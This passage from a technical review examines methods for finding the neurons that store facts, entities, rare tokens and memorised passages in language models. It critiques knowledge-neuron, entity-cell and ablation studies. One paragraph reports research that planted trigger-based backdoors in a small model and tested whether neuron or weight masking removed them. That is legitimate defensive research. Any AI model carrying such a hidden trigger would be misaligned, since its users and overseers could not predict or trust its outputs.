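4. Of these, keep only the neurons that appear in more than a set share of the phrasings. This share starts at 70% and moves in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

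Step 4 assumes that all phrasings of a fact use the same neurons for the fact itself, and different neurons for wording and grammar.

Integrated gradients work by raising a neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value and adding up the effect on the answer along the way. Let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when neuron *i* has activation *z*, let P′ be the slope of that curve, and let aᵢ be the neuron's actual activation. The score is:

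score(i) = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′(s·aᵢ) ds ≈ (aᵢ / m) × Σ P′(k·aᵢ / m), for k = 1 to m

Dai and colleagues used m = 20 steps, but the toy layer from the first section is simple enough to work through by hand with three steps. In that layer, neuron 1 has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of "Ouagadougou", so the slope at any point is P × (1 − P).

| Activation | Probability of "Ouagadougou" | Slope |
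|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.132 |

The slopes add up to 0.60, and multiplying by 3/3 gives a score of 0.60. With 20 steps the score would be 0.629, and the exact integral is 0.632. A simpler method that multiplies the activation by the slope at its actual value would give only 3 × 0.132 = 0.40, because the curve flattens as the probability approaches 1.

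The exact value is also the difference between the probability with the neuron (84%) and without it (21%). In general, if only one neuron changes, the integral equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero. Computing the integral separately for all 36,864 neurons would be very slow. Dai and colleagues report only 13.3 seconds per fact, so they probably scaled many neurons together, in which case the scores only approximate the effect of removing each neuron alone.

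The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The low number is weak evidence that BERT stores facts compactly, since step 4 adjusts the filter until the average falls between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. As a control, the researchers selected neurons by activation alone and applied the same filter. Setting the control neurons to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

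The suppression test is only partly independent of the selection procedure, which already chooses neurons by estimating the effect of setting them to zero. Two other results are more informative. Pairs of facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while pairs of different types shared 0.09. For the control neurons, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. The researchers also collected new texts from the web and hid the answer wherever it appeared. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that originally contained both the subject and the answer, but 0.019 on texts about the subject alone. The neurons are therefore fairly specific, although a fact shares more than a quarter of its neurons, on average, with another fact of the same type.

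Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But adding a large multiple of a word's vector to the output vector of any neuron active on the prompt should promote that word, whether or not the neuron stored the old answer. Random neurons are often inactive, so equally active neurons with low scores would have been a better control.

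### Grammar neurons and rephrased questions

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar, using pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the procedure selected the same neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". It selected a second neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that". Setting the first neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both".

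The plural neuron did not follow grammar exactly. Setting it to zero also made "scattered" less likely, although the word can precede singular nouns ("scattered rioting") as well as plural ones ("scattered houses"). "Scattered" occurs mostly with plural nouns, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. They argue that feed-forward layers store such "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

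They also object that editing these neurons seldom changes the model's answer. In the grammar tests, editing reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The grammar result shows that the procedure isn't specific to facts. It would find a few neurons for almost any regular pattern in the output, so finding some for a fact isn't evidence that facts are stored separately. But a neuron could still help with a fact even though other neurons help with plurals, and the researchers' distinction between patterns and knowledge depends partly on how one defines knowledge. The low success rates are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to delete a fact. If a handful of neurons stored the whole fact, removing them should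 change the answer much more often.

A further problem concerns the assumption behind step 4. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for neurons separately for each phrasing of a fact and measured how far the results agreed:

consistency = (neurons found for more than one phrasing) / (neurons found for any phrasing)

Suppose three phrasings of a fact yield the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G}. Only one of the seven neurons, A, appears in more than one set, so the consistency is 1/7, or 0.14. Chen and colleagues classed facts below a fixed threshold as inconsistent. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent by all three search methods they tried, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2.

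The remaining facts were not very consistent either. In Llama 3 8B, their average consistency was between 0.16 and 0.19, close to the value in the made-up example. Some of the disagreement between phrasings may be noise. The three search methods could also share the same errors, because they are all variants of integrated gradients.

As a separate check, the researchers erased the neurons they had found for one phrasing of a fact and scored how well the edit worked on the other phrasings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama 3 8B, the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing of an inconsistent fact raised the score to 0.40, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

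Chen and colleagues responded by amending the theory of knowledge neurons. They propose that the neurons belong to a question rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which ones to activate. In support, they found that weakening the strongest attention connections lowered the activation of a question's own neurons but had little effect on the neurons for its other phrasings. They also proposed a better selection rule, which scores each neuron by its average activation score across phrasings minus a penalty for variation:

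score = β₁ × mean − β₂ × standard deviation

For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing neurons chosen this way scored 0.30 on other phrasings and 0.88 on unrelated facts, and raised perplexity by only 9%. This is clearly better than erasing everything, but the edit still fails on most rephrased questions. It also requires a good list of phrasings in advance, and a person trying to recover a deleted fact could use a phrasing that isn't on the list.

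### Rare-token neurons

Rare words are easier to study than rare facts because researchers can count how often each token occurs in the training data. In *Emergent Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li looked for neurons with an unusually large effect on rare tokens. Their follow-up a few months later, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), extended the work to more models and compared the results with those for common tokens.

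Their procedure uses mean ablation on the last feed-forward layer, whose output goes almost directly into the word scores. For each neuron, they replace its activation aᵢ with its average āᵢ over a sample of text. If *x* is the final vector and vᵢ the neuron's output vector, the changed vector is:

x̃ = x + (āᵢ − aᵢ) × vᵢ

They then measure how much the loss on each rare token changes and average the absolute values:

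influence(i) = average of |loss with x̃ − loss with x|

Because the measure uses absolute changes in loss, it detects neurons that suppress rare words as well as neurons that promote them. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 on one rare token and lowers it by 0.3 on another, its influence is 0.3 rather than 0.

The text was a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. In the later study, the researchers excluded extremely rare tokens because these behaved erratically, then defined rare tokens as those in the bottom 15% by frequency. They tested models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families.

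When they ranked the neurons by influence and plotted influence against rank on logarithmic axes, most of the influential neurons fell along a straight line. A small group at the top, which they call the plateau, lay above it. In Pythia-410M, the plateau contained 1.7% of the layer's 4,096 neurons, or about 70, and in the later study it contained around 1%. Another 87.4% of the neurons in Pythia-410M had very little influence. The plateau was absent early in training and then grew. For common tokens, the same plot had no plateau.

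The comparison with common tokens is the best evidence that these neurons are related to rarity. It does not show that each neuron handles a particular rare word, because the measure averages over all rare tokens, so a neuron that affects many of them slightly can rank as high as one that affects a few strongly. Liu and colleagues built on work by Stolfo and colleagues, who found neurons that shift each word's score in proportion to that word's frequency. Such a neuron would influence every rare word without storing anything about any of them.

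The researchers also tested whether plateau neurons work together. They counted the independent patterns of activity needed to account for 95% of the variation in a group of neurons, then divided by the size of the group. In *Distributed Specialization*, this ratio was 0.72–0.81 for plateau neurons and 0.82–0.90 for random ones, so the plateau neurons are somewhat more coordinated. The earlier paper described much stronger coordination, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same group. However, its appendix gives correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052, and for neurons that promote rare words in two of the GPT-2 models, these were no higher than for random neurons. One possible reason is that cosine similarity, unlike correlation, does not subtract each neuron's average. Two neurons whose activations are usually positive can therefore have a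 high cosine similarity even if they vary independently.

The researchers describe the neurons as distributed rather than clustered, but their table only partly supports this. They linked neurons that carry information about each other's activity and computed a modularity score, which is higher when the links fall into distinct communities.

| Model | Plateau neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
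| Pythia 1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Liu and colleagues call this pattern inconsistent because only the difference for Pythia 2.8B was statistically significant. But the plateau neurons scored higher than the random neurons in all five models, and more than twice as high in two of them. If there were no real difference, the plateau neurons would score higher in all five models only about 3% of the time. The table is better evidence for moderate clustering than for none. The term "spatially distributed" is also misleading, because the neurons in a feed-forward layer have no spatial arrangement and can be reordered without changing the output.

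The researchers found no sign that specialized attention heads direct rare words to these neurons. Removing a head they had selected for its influence changed the neurons' activity no more than removing a random one. All these results concern the last feed-forward layer, and they acknowledge that earlier layers and attention probably help predict rare words.

### Entity cells

The most direct evidence for single neurons with specific content comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris, whatever the question about it. Their procedure is:

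1. Write prompts that mention the entity in different contexts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".
2. Record the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name.
3. Convert each activation to a *z*-score, using the neuron's average and standard deviation on 399 general prompts.
4. Rank the neurons by stability and take the top one as the candidate entity cell.

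The stability score is:

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + 0.000001)

A neuron with *z*-scores of 8, 9 and 10 has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so it scores 99. A neuron with *z*-scores of 2, 9 and 16 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.7, so it scores 14. The formula gives high scores to neurons that are strongly and evenly active. Because it squares the mean, it can also select neurons with strongly negative activations.

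The study used only two prompts per entity, which makes the ranking less reliable. A weakly active neuron with *z*-scores of 3.00 and 3.01 would get a ranking score of about 1,800, while a strongly active one with *z*-scores of 20 and 22 would get 441. In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will have nearly equal *z*-scores on the two prompts by chance, so the candidates need to be tested by intervention.

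Yona and colleagues applied the procedure to 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers. They note that nothing in the architecture requires this. However, the score itself may favour early layers, because attention has had little opportunity there to mix the rest of the prompt into the name, so activations should vary less between prompts.

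Yona and colleagues tested the candidates by multiplying each neuron's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 12% of its original level, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 99.6%. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially reduced recall of the entity without destabilising the model. They interpret this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But multiplying by −3 is a much stronger intervention than removing a neuron, so the model might still recall the facts if the neuron were merely absent. If a neuron has an activation of 5, setting it to zero subtracts 5 times its output vector, while a factor of −3 subtracts 20 times that vector.

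They also tested whether activating an entity's cell could make the model produce facts about that entity without seeing its name. They replaced the name in each question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. Then they activated one entity's cell at that position. A question counted as correct if the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. With the real name, the model got 109 of 262 questions right. On those 109, activating the right cell gave a correct result in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for another entity's cell.

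This is a large effect for a single neuron, but the researchers warn that the figure may overstate it, because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and reported the best result. Using the top five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

Yona and colleagues found that the cell for a name often stayed the same when they changed the spelling, used an acronym or wrote the name in another script. They conclude that a cell represents the entity rather than a particular string of tokens. But some cells in their list may respond largely to the final word of a name. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the procedure reads activations at the end of the name. Names with the same final word do not always share a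 cell, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. But suppressing the cell for Atlético de Madrid would probably also damage the model's recall of facts about the city.

Results were weaker in other model families:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
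| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the last four models, candidate cells were also less concentrated in the early layers, and only 30% to 50% of the altered names gave the same cell. In OLMo-7B, suppressing the cell for one entity also reduced recall of the control entity. A version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, so the cells remain after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B probably does have entity cells, but they are not a general feature of how language models store facts.

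### An attempt to trace how a model looks up a fact

These procedures rank neurons but don't show how the neurons compute an answer. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out the full computation a model uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. They studied about 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B and reduced the relevant part of the model to five feed-forward layers. These layers take the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and produce the sport with 86% accuracy.

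Simple addition is not enough for this task. The model needs to link both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without linking every other Michael or Duncan to it. Suppose a neuron's input is a plain sum of a contribution from the first name and one from the surname. Then:

input(Michael Jordan) + input(Tim Duncan) = input(Michael Duncan) + input(Tim Jordan)

If both real players exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the invented ones must exceed it too.

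In the simplest solution, individual neurons would detect combinations of names. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, is active only when both names are present. All three predictions tested for this idea failed.

Cutting the connections between the five layers significantly reduced accuracy, especially cutting those from the first of the five. The layers therefore need each other's output, so the neurons do not each do the whole job alone.

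The researchers also tested whether the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, as they should if they recognise the name. They found nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan and ablated each neuron in the five layers in turn. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The effects were even moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

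Finally, the neurons that affect the sport most directly should detect the combination of names themselves. To measure this, the researchers computed:

excess = A(Michael Jordan) − A(Michael, other surname) − A(other first name, Jordan) + A(neither)

Here A is the average activation. A neuron that adds up the names might have activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for an excess of 0, while one that requires both names would have 1, 0, 0 and 0, for an excess of 1. For a typical neuron, about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so most of the combining happened in earlier layers.

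The researchers then considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and later layers look up the code. The evidence was mixed, because the early layers did break up the additive structure of the names, but a probe could already read some information about the sport from those layers, which would not be possible if they only scrambled the names. The researchers thought their attempt to explain the mechanism had mostly failed.

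One neuron had a recognisable role. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and it separated the two groups with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, so the measured effect depends heavily on the choice of ablation. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, including the word "External" in the heading "External links". Because it responds to baseball players as a class, deleting it to remove one player's sport would affect the others too.

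The results for Michael Jordan are hard to reconcile with entity cells. If Pythia had a single neuron in those five layers that gave access to everything about Jordan, it should have mattered for all nine facts and raised the correlations between them. The two studies used different models and interventions, and the Pythia experiment did not cover the first two layers, where many of Qwen's entity cells are. Since entity cells were much less common outside the Qwen family, a difference between the models is a plausible explanation for the conflict.

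### Why these neurons don't settle the question for rare facts

Entity cells are the closest match to the idea of a neuron with its own content, but Yona and colleagues chose their 200 entities for popularity. Names such as Paris and Barack Obama appear in a huge number of documents in the model's training data, so finding a cell for Paris is not evidence that the model has one for a private individual who appears in a single article.

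The number of neurons also limits how many entities could have their own. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons, while English Wikipedia has millions of articles. If the model can recall something about more than 114,000 entities, some of them must share neurons in those layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports such sharing in the early layers of Pythia models, where single neurons respond to many unrelated word combinations and several neurons together represent a phrase such as "social security". Any neurons dedicated to single entities are probably for common ones, because those affect the loss most often.

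Even a perfect entity cell would be too broad for many deletion requests. Suppressing it reduces recall of the entity in general, so doing so could not remove one little-known fact about a famous person and leave the rest. Rare-token neurons are also too broad, because they influence rare words as a class. Ablating them to remove an unusual surname would change the model's predictions for many other rare words.

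A model may use the same neurons less consistently across phrasings for rare facts than for common ones. Chen and colleagues speculate that the facts with consistent neurons are the ones a model has learned well, but they leave this question to future work. If they are right, rare facts would be the hardest to trace to knowledge neurons, because each phrasing would lead to a different set. Merullo and colleagues found that rare facts rely more on narrowly used weight directions, which is a reason to expect some difference but is not evidence that rare facts have neurons of their own.

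A direct test would apply the entity-cell procedure to entities of varying popularity, using only questions that the model already answers correctly. Otherwise, a failure to find cells for rare entities might only mean that the model had never learned the facts. The test would then suppress each cell and check whether the model still recalls the intended entity, others with similar names and unrelated ones.

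Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct feed-forward layers that hold chosen facts instead of searching for facts in existing layers. They note that it is still unclear how trained models store facts. Their method can show what a feed-forward layer is able to store, but a trained model may store the same facts in another way.

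## Finding the neurons behind a memorised passage

The neurons behind a memorised passage are in one way easier to find than those behind a fact, because the passage has one exact wording and an experimenter can check every token. But the passage is also dozens of tokens long, and the model may rely on different neurons for each one. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) made the first systematic comparison of methods for finding these neurons, testing five methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

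All five methods start with a passage split into a prompt and a continuation, and score every feed-forward neuron by its importance to the continuation. The researcher then takes the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, for example the top 0.5%.

### Five ways to score neurons

The most direct method, Zero-Out, sets one neuron to zero at a time and records how much the loss on the continuation rises:

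score(i) = loss with neuron i at zero − normal loss

Zero-Out needs a separate run for every neuron. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 of them, and scoring them for one passage took about 8.5 hours on one GPU. Scoring them for all 500 test passages would have taken about six months, so Chang and colleagues did not test Zero-Out on this model.

Zero-Out also underestimates the importance of redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons in the toy layer from the first section each add 3 to the score of "Ouagadougou". The word's probability is 99% with both neurons, 84% with one and 21% with neither. Removing either neuron alone raises the loss by 0.16, but removing both raises it by 1.54, almost five times the sum of the separate effects.

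The cheapest method, Activations, needs a single run of the model and takes about 0.3 seconds. It measures how much each neuron writes to the residual stream, averaged over the tokens of the continuation:

score(i) = average of |aᵢ| × length of vᵢ

A neuron can write a large vector to the residual stream without affecting which token the model predicts next. Suppose a memorised serial number continues with 7, and the only other candidate is 4. Suppose also that the residual stream has only two entries, the scores of 7 and 4, and that two neurons write to it.

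| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Activations score | Probability of 7 without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (1, 1) | 7.1 | 88% |
| B | 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 50% |

With both neurons active, the two candidate digits score 7 and 5, and the digit 7 has a probability of 88%. Neuron A gets a much higher score than neuron B, but it raises both candidates equally, so removing it doesn't change their probabilities. Neuron B makes the model prefer the right digit.

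The third method is integrated gradients, which the previous section described for facts. Chang and colleagues scaled all the neurons in a layer together, from zero to their actual activations, in 20 steps. This took about 43 minutes per passage, and using up to 300 steps did not improve the results. Scaling neurons together helps when one neuron can back up another. If the two "Ouagadougou" neurons are in the same layer, each gets a score of 0.39, half of their joint effect on the probability, whereas removing one alone lowers the probability by only 0.15. But the score depends on how the network behaves when a whole layer's activations are scaled down, which never happens in normal use.

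The last two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, are forms of pruning. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1. All mask values start at 1. Training then changes only the mask, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise:

loss on the continuation + λ × (sum of all mᵢ)

The second term pushes every mask value towards zero, and the first counteracts this for neurons that help produce the passage. Each neuron's score is its final mask value. Slimming takes about 12 seconds, and it can account for neurons' joint effects because it adjusts all the mask values at once.

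Slimming tends to leave many mask values partway between 0 and 1. A value such as 0.4 is hard to interpret, since the later test either keeps a neuron or removes it. Hard Concrete reduces this problem by adding randomness. At each training step, it draws a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron from a distribution that training adjusts. It then stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, and one of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. The penalty depends on how likely each neuron's mask is to be above zero. The method takes about a minute.

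Both mask methods are sensitive to their settings, including λ. They can also mislead because they search for neurons that are enough to produce the passage when the others are turned down. If two neurons do the same job, the penalty favours keeping only one. Ablating that neuron in the full model leaves the other in place, so the model may still recite the passage.

### Recovering neurons chosen in advance

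Nobody knows where a trained model stores a given passage, so attribution scores can't be checked against the correct neurons. Checking one attribution method against another would only measure how far the two agree. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing new text into neurons they had chosen.

The researchers took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of a model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the loss on the sentence was below 0.05. They then measured recall, the share of the chosen neurons that each method found. The table gives the results for the models in which 0.1% of the neurons were trained.

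| Method | GPT-2 XL, top 0.1% | GPT-2 XL, top 0.5% | Pythia-2.8B, top 0.1% | Pythia-2.8B, top 0.5% | Pythia-6.9B, top 0.1% | Pythia-6.9B, top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 86.7% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 69.5% | 48.3% | 73.9% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
| Zero-Out | 14.3% | 31.9% | 16.5% | 26.6% | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.7% | 18.0% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
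| Activations | 7.5% | 30.6% | 21.6% | 52.5% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance, and the two mask methods clearly did best. But recall does not measure how many neurons were selected wrongly. Hard Concrete found 82.3% of the right neurons in Pythia-6.9B by selecting five times as many neurons as actually stored the sentence, so only about one in six of its selections was correct.

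The mask methods rank at the top in the same order in both of Chang and colleagues' tests, but the order of the other methods differs, although the paper reports the same ranking of all five, with Activations last. In this test, Activations beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models, and it also beat Zero-Out in the one model where they ran Zero-Out. This may be because the training changed only output vectors, and the Activations score includes the length of the output vector.

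The neurons trained to store a sentence are an imperfect answer key, since the model may not use all of them to produce it. Recall was higher when 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence than when 1% did, perhaps because the model then had to use nearly all of them. During ordinary training, a model can also spread a passage across any of its weights, including those in attention.

### Deleting passages the model already knows

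The second test uses passages that the models memorised in their original training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each Pythia model, each with a 32-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. They required the model to predict at least 90% of the continuation's tokens and to come within 20 characters of the true text when generating freely. They also discarded repetitive and near-duplicate passages. For GPT-2 XL, whose training data are not public, they searched by hand and found 105 passages, including poems, software licences, speeches and postal addresses. They used five passages per model to tune the methods and the rest for testing.

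For each passage, they set the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest, which they left out because ablating it damaged all memorised passages alike. They then measured how many tokens of the continuation the model still predicted, giving it the correct preceding text each time so that one mistake would not affect later predictions. They took the same measurement on all the other memorised passages. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for Pythia-6.9B, in percentage points.

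| Method | Target passage, 0.1% | Other passages, 0.1% | Target passage, 0.5% | Other passages, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.2 | 3.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 24.1 | 4.2 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9 | 2.3 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 11.5 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In Chang and colleagues' main result, ablating the 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens. Accuracy had started at almost 100%, so the model still predicted about 42% of them. That may be close to complete forgetting, because a model can guess many tokens of an ordinary passage. Eichin and colleagues found that a smaller Pythia model ranked the correct token first for somewhat over 40% of the tokens in passages it had not memorised. But Chang and colleagues did not test matched passages that their model had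 not memorised, and an average of 42% could also mean that the model still remembered some passages in full and had forgotten others.

Perplexity on general text changed by 0.52, about 10% of the original 5.24, which is a noticeable side effect of removing one 48-token continuation.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-2 XL stores a passage in a single layer by comparing ablation of about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers with ablation of the top 300 in one layer. Spreading the ablation removed more of the target passage than concentrating it in any single layer except the lowest, where ablation also badly damaged recall of the other passages. With the Zero-Out and Activations scores, ablating 300 neurons across layers removed more than ablating 1,500 in one layer, except in the bottom layers. The comparison somewhat favours spreading, because it takes only the six or seven top-ranked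 neurons from each layer, while the single-layer version includes much lower-ranked ones. Even so, it is good evidence that no single layer holds the whole passage.

### Why the neurons also served other passages

Hard Concrete removed the most target text from Pythia-6.9B, but at the larger setting it also did the most damage to other memorised passages. The 14.7-point drop for those passages is the average effect of ablating neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a different passage. It is therefore a much better baseline for the 57.7-point drop on target passages than the 0.2-point drop from ablating random neurons. Against that baseline, about a quarter of the effect is not specific to the target passage.

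One reason is the number of neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.5% of each layer adds up to about 2,500 neurons across the model. Even by the least favourable capacity estimate in the second section, a natural 64-token passage needs about two neurons' worth of weights, so nearly all the capacity of those 2,500 neurons must be available for other content.

The training objective contributes too. Hard Concrete and Slimming select neurons that keep the loss on one passage low, and a neuron that supports English grammar or recitation in general does that very well. Neither objective penalises a neuron for being useful for other passages.

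Ablating the neurons selected for one postal address in GPT-2 XL also often made the model forget other addresses. Neurons for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped, as did those for the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. The researchers found web pages that collect famous quotations from several of these works, so the model may have learned some of them together. They suggest that either the methods are too crude to separate related passages or the model uses the same neurons for them, but their experiments do not show which is correct. The second explanation is plausible, given how much ordinary stories share with general language ability in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

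### Later comparisons

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, reran all five methods on small models and three of them on Pythia, using the passages that Chang and colleagues collected. They also tested methods that mask individual weights instead of neurons. One of these, Subnet, trains a mask to find the weights responsible for the memorised text. BalancedSubnet, their extension of Subnet, adds a penalty, missing from Hard Concrete, for selecting weights that matter for other text.

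| Method | Pythia-2.8B, passages still memorised | Pythia-2.8B, perplexity | Pythia-6.9B, passages still memorised | Pythia-6.9B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Activations | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

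Activations did about as well here as Hard Concrete, although it had removed the least target text in the earlier deletion test. The difference in scoring probably explains much of this change. Sakarvadia and colleagues measured how much of the whole memorised set survived, which favoured ablating neurons that many passages share. The earlier test counted ablating shared neurons as collateral damage.

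They conclude that masking weights works better than masking neurons, but their table suggests that the penalty matters more than masking weights instead of neurons. On Pythia-2.8B, Subnet and Hard Concrete removed similar amounts of memorised text and raised perplexity by similar amounts, while BalancedSubnet removed nearly as much and raised perplexity by only 5%. A next step would be to add the same penalty to a neuron mask.

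The ranking also changed with the type of content. In a small four-layer language model, the researchers planted passages with random errors and, separately, backdoors, in which a trigger makes the model repeat one fixed token. All five neuron methods removed every memorised error but none of the backdoors. BalancedSubnet removed all the backdoors, but perplexity rose from 63 to 72. A method that does well on one kind of memorised text therefore needs to be tested separately on other kinds.

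Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built a more realistic version of the test with chosen locations. They criticise the earlier version for training the chosen weights on the new sentence alone. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers. Ordinary text could change any weight. The 1,200 invented people were split into six groups, and text about each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network, including attention.

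They then ran three existing methods for making models forget and checked whether the edits fell on the right weights. They scored each method by the probability that a random weight from the right set showed more sign of editing than a random weight from outside it, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515. A simple method given the right locations scored 0.915, and it made the model forget roughly as much as the best of the others did, with less loss of general ability.

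The 0.515 figure measures where editing methods change weights, and an edit can suppress an output from somewhere other than where the model stores it, as with the cancelling neuron in the first section. Boglioni and colleagues did not test Hard Concrete or the other four scoring methods, so the figure does not show how well those work. The test also does not establish that ordinary training would confine personal details to 5% of the weights. It is mainly useful as a better answer key, and it would be worth running the five scoring methods against it.

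### Neurons that separate recall from reasoning

Some of the neurons shared by different memorised passages might support recall in general. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons whose activity differs depending on whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out. They designed two tasks in which recall and reasoning produce different outputs.

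In the first task, the model learned during training to associate people's names with particular colours. The prompt then gives new information, for instance that Vicky and Rose are both eagles and that Rose is crimson, and asks for Vicky's colour. A model that reasons from the prompt answers "crimson", while one that repeats its training might answer "red". In the second task, the model adds four numbers. For ten pairs of numbers, such as 91 and 497 in the last two positions, it learned during training to output a fixed code instead of the sum.

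The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, stopping when a model showed both behaviours. They collected thousands of pairs of almost identical prompts on which the model behaved differently. In the colour task, the two prompts had the same statements in a different order, and in the sums, the first two numbers changed places. For each unit, they averaged the difference in activation between the two behaviours. The differences were small in early layers and larger in later ones.

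To test for a causal role, the researchers shifted the units most correlated with the behaviour, each in proportion to its average difference. The table shows how often this switched the model to the intended behaviour.

| Task and model | From recall to reasoning | From reasoning to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, GPT-2 Medium | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| Colours, Llama 3.2 3B | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Sums, GPT-2 | 70.3% | 67.6% |
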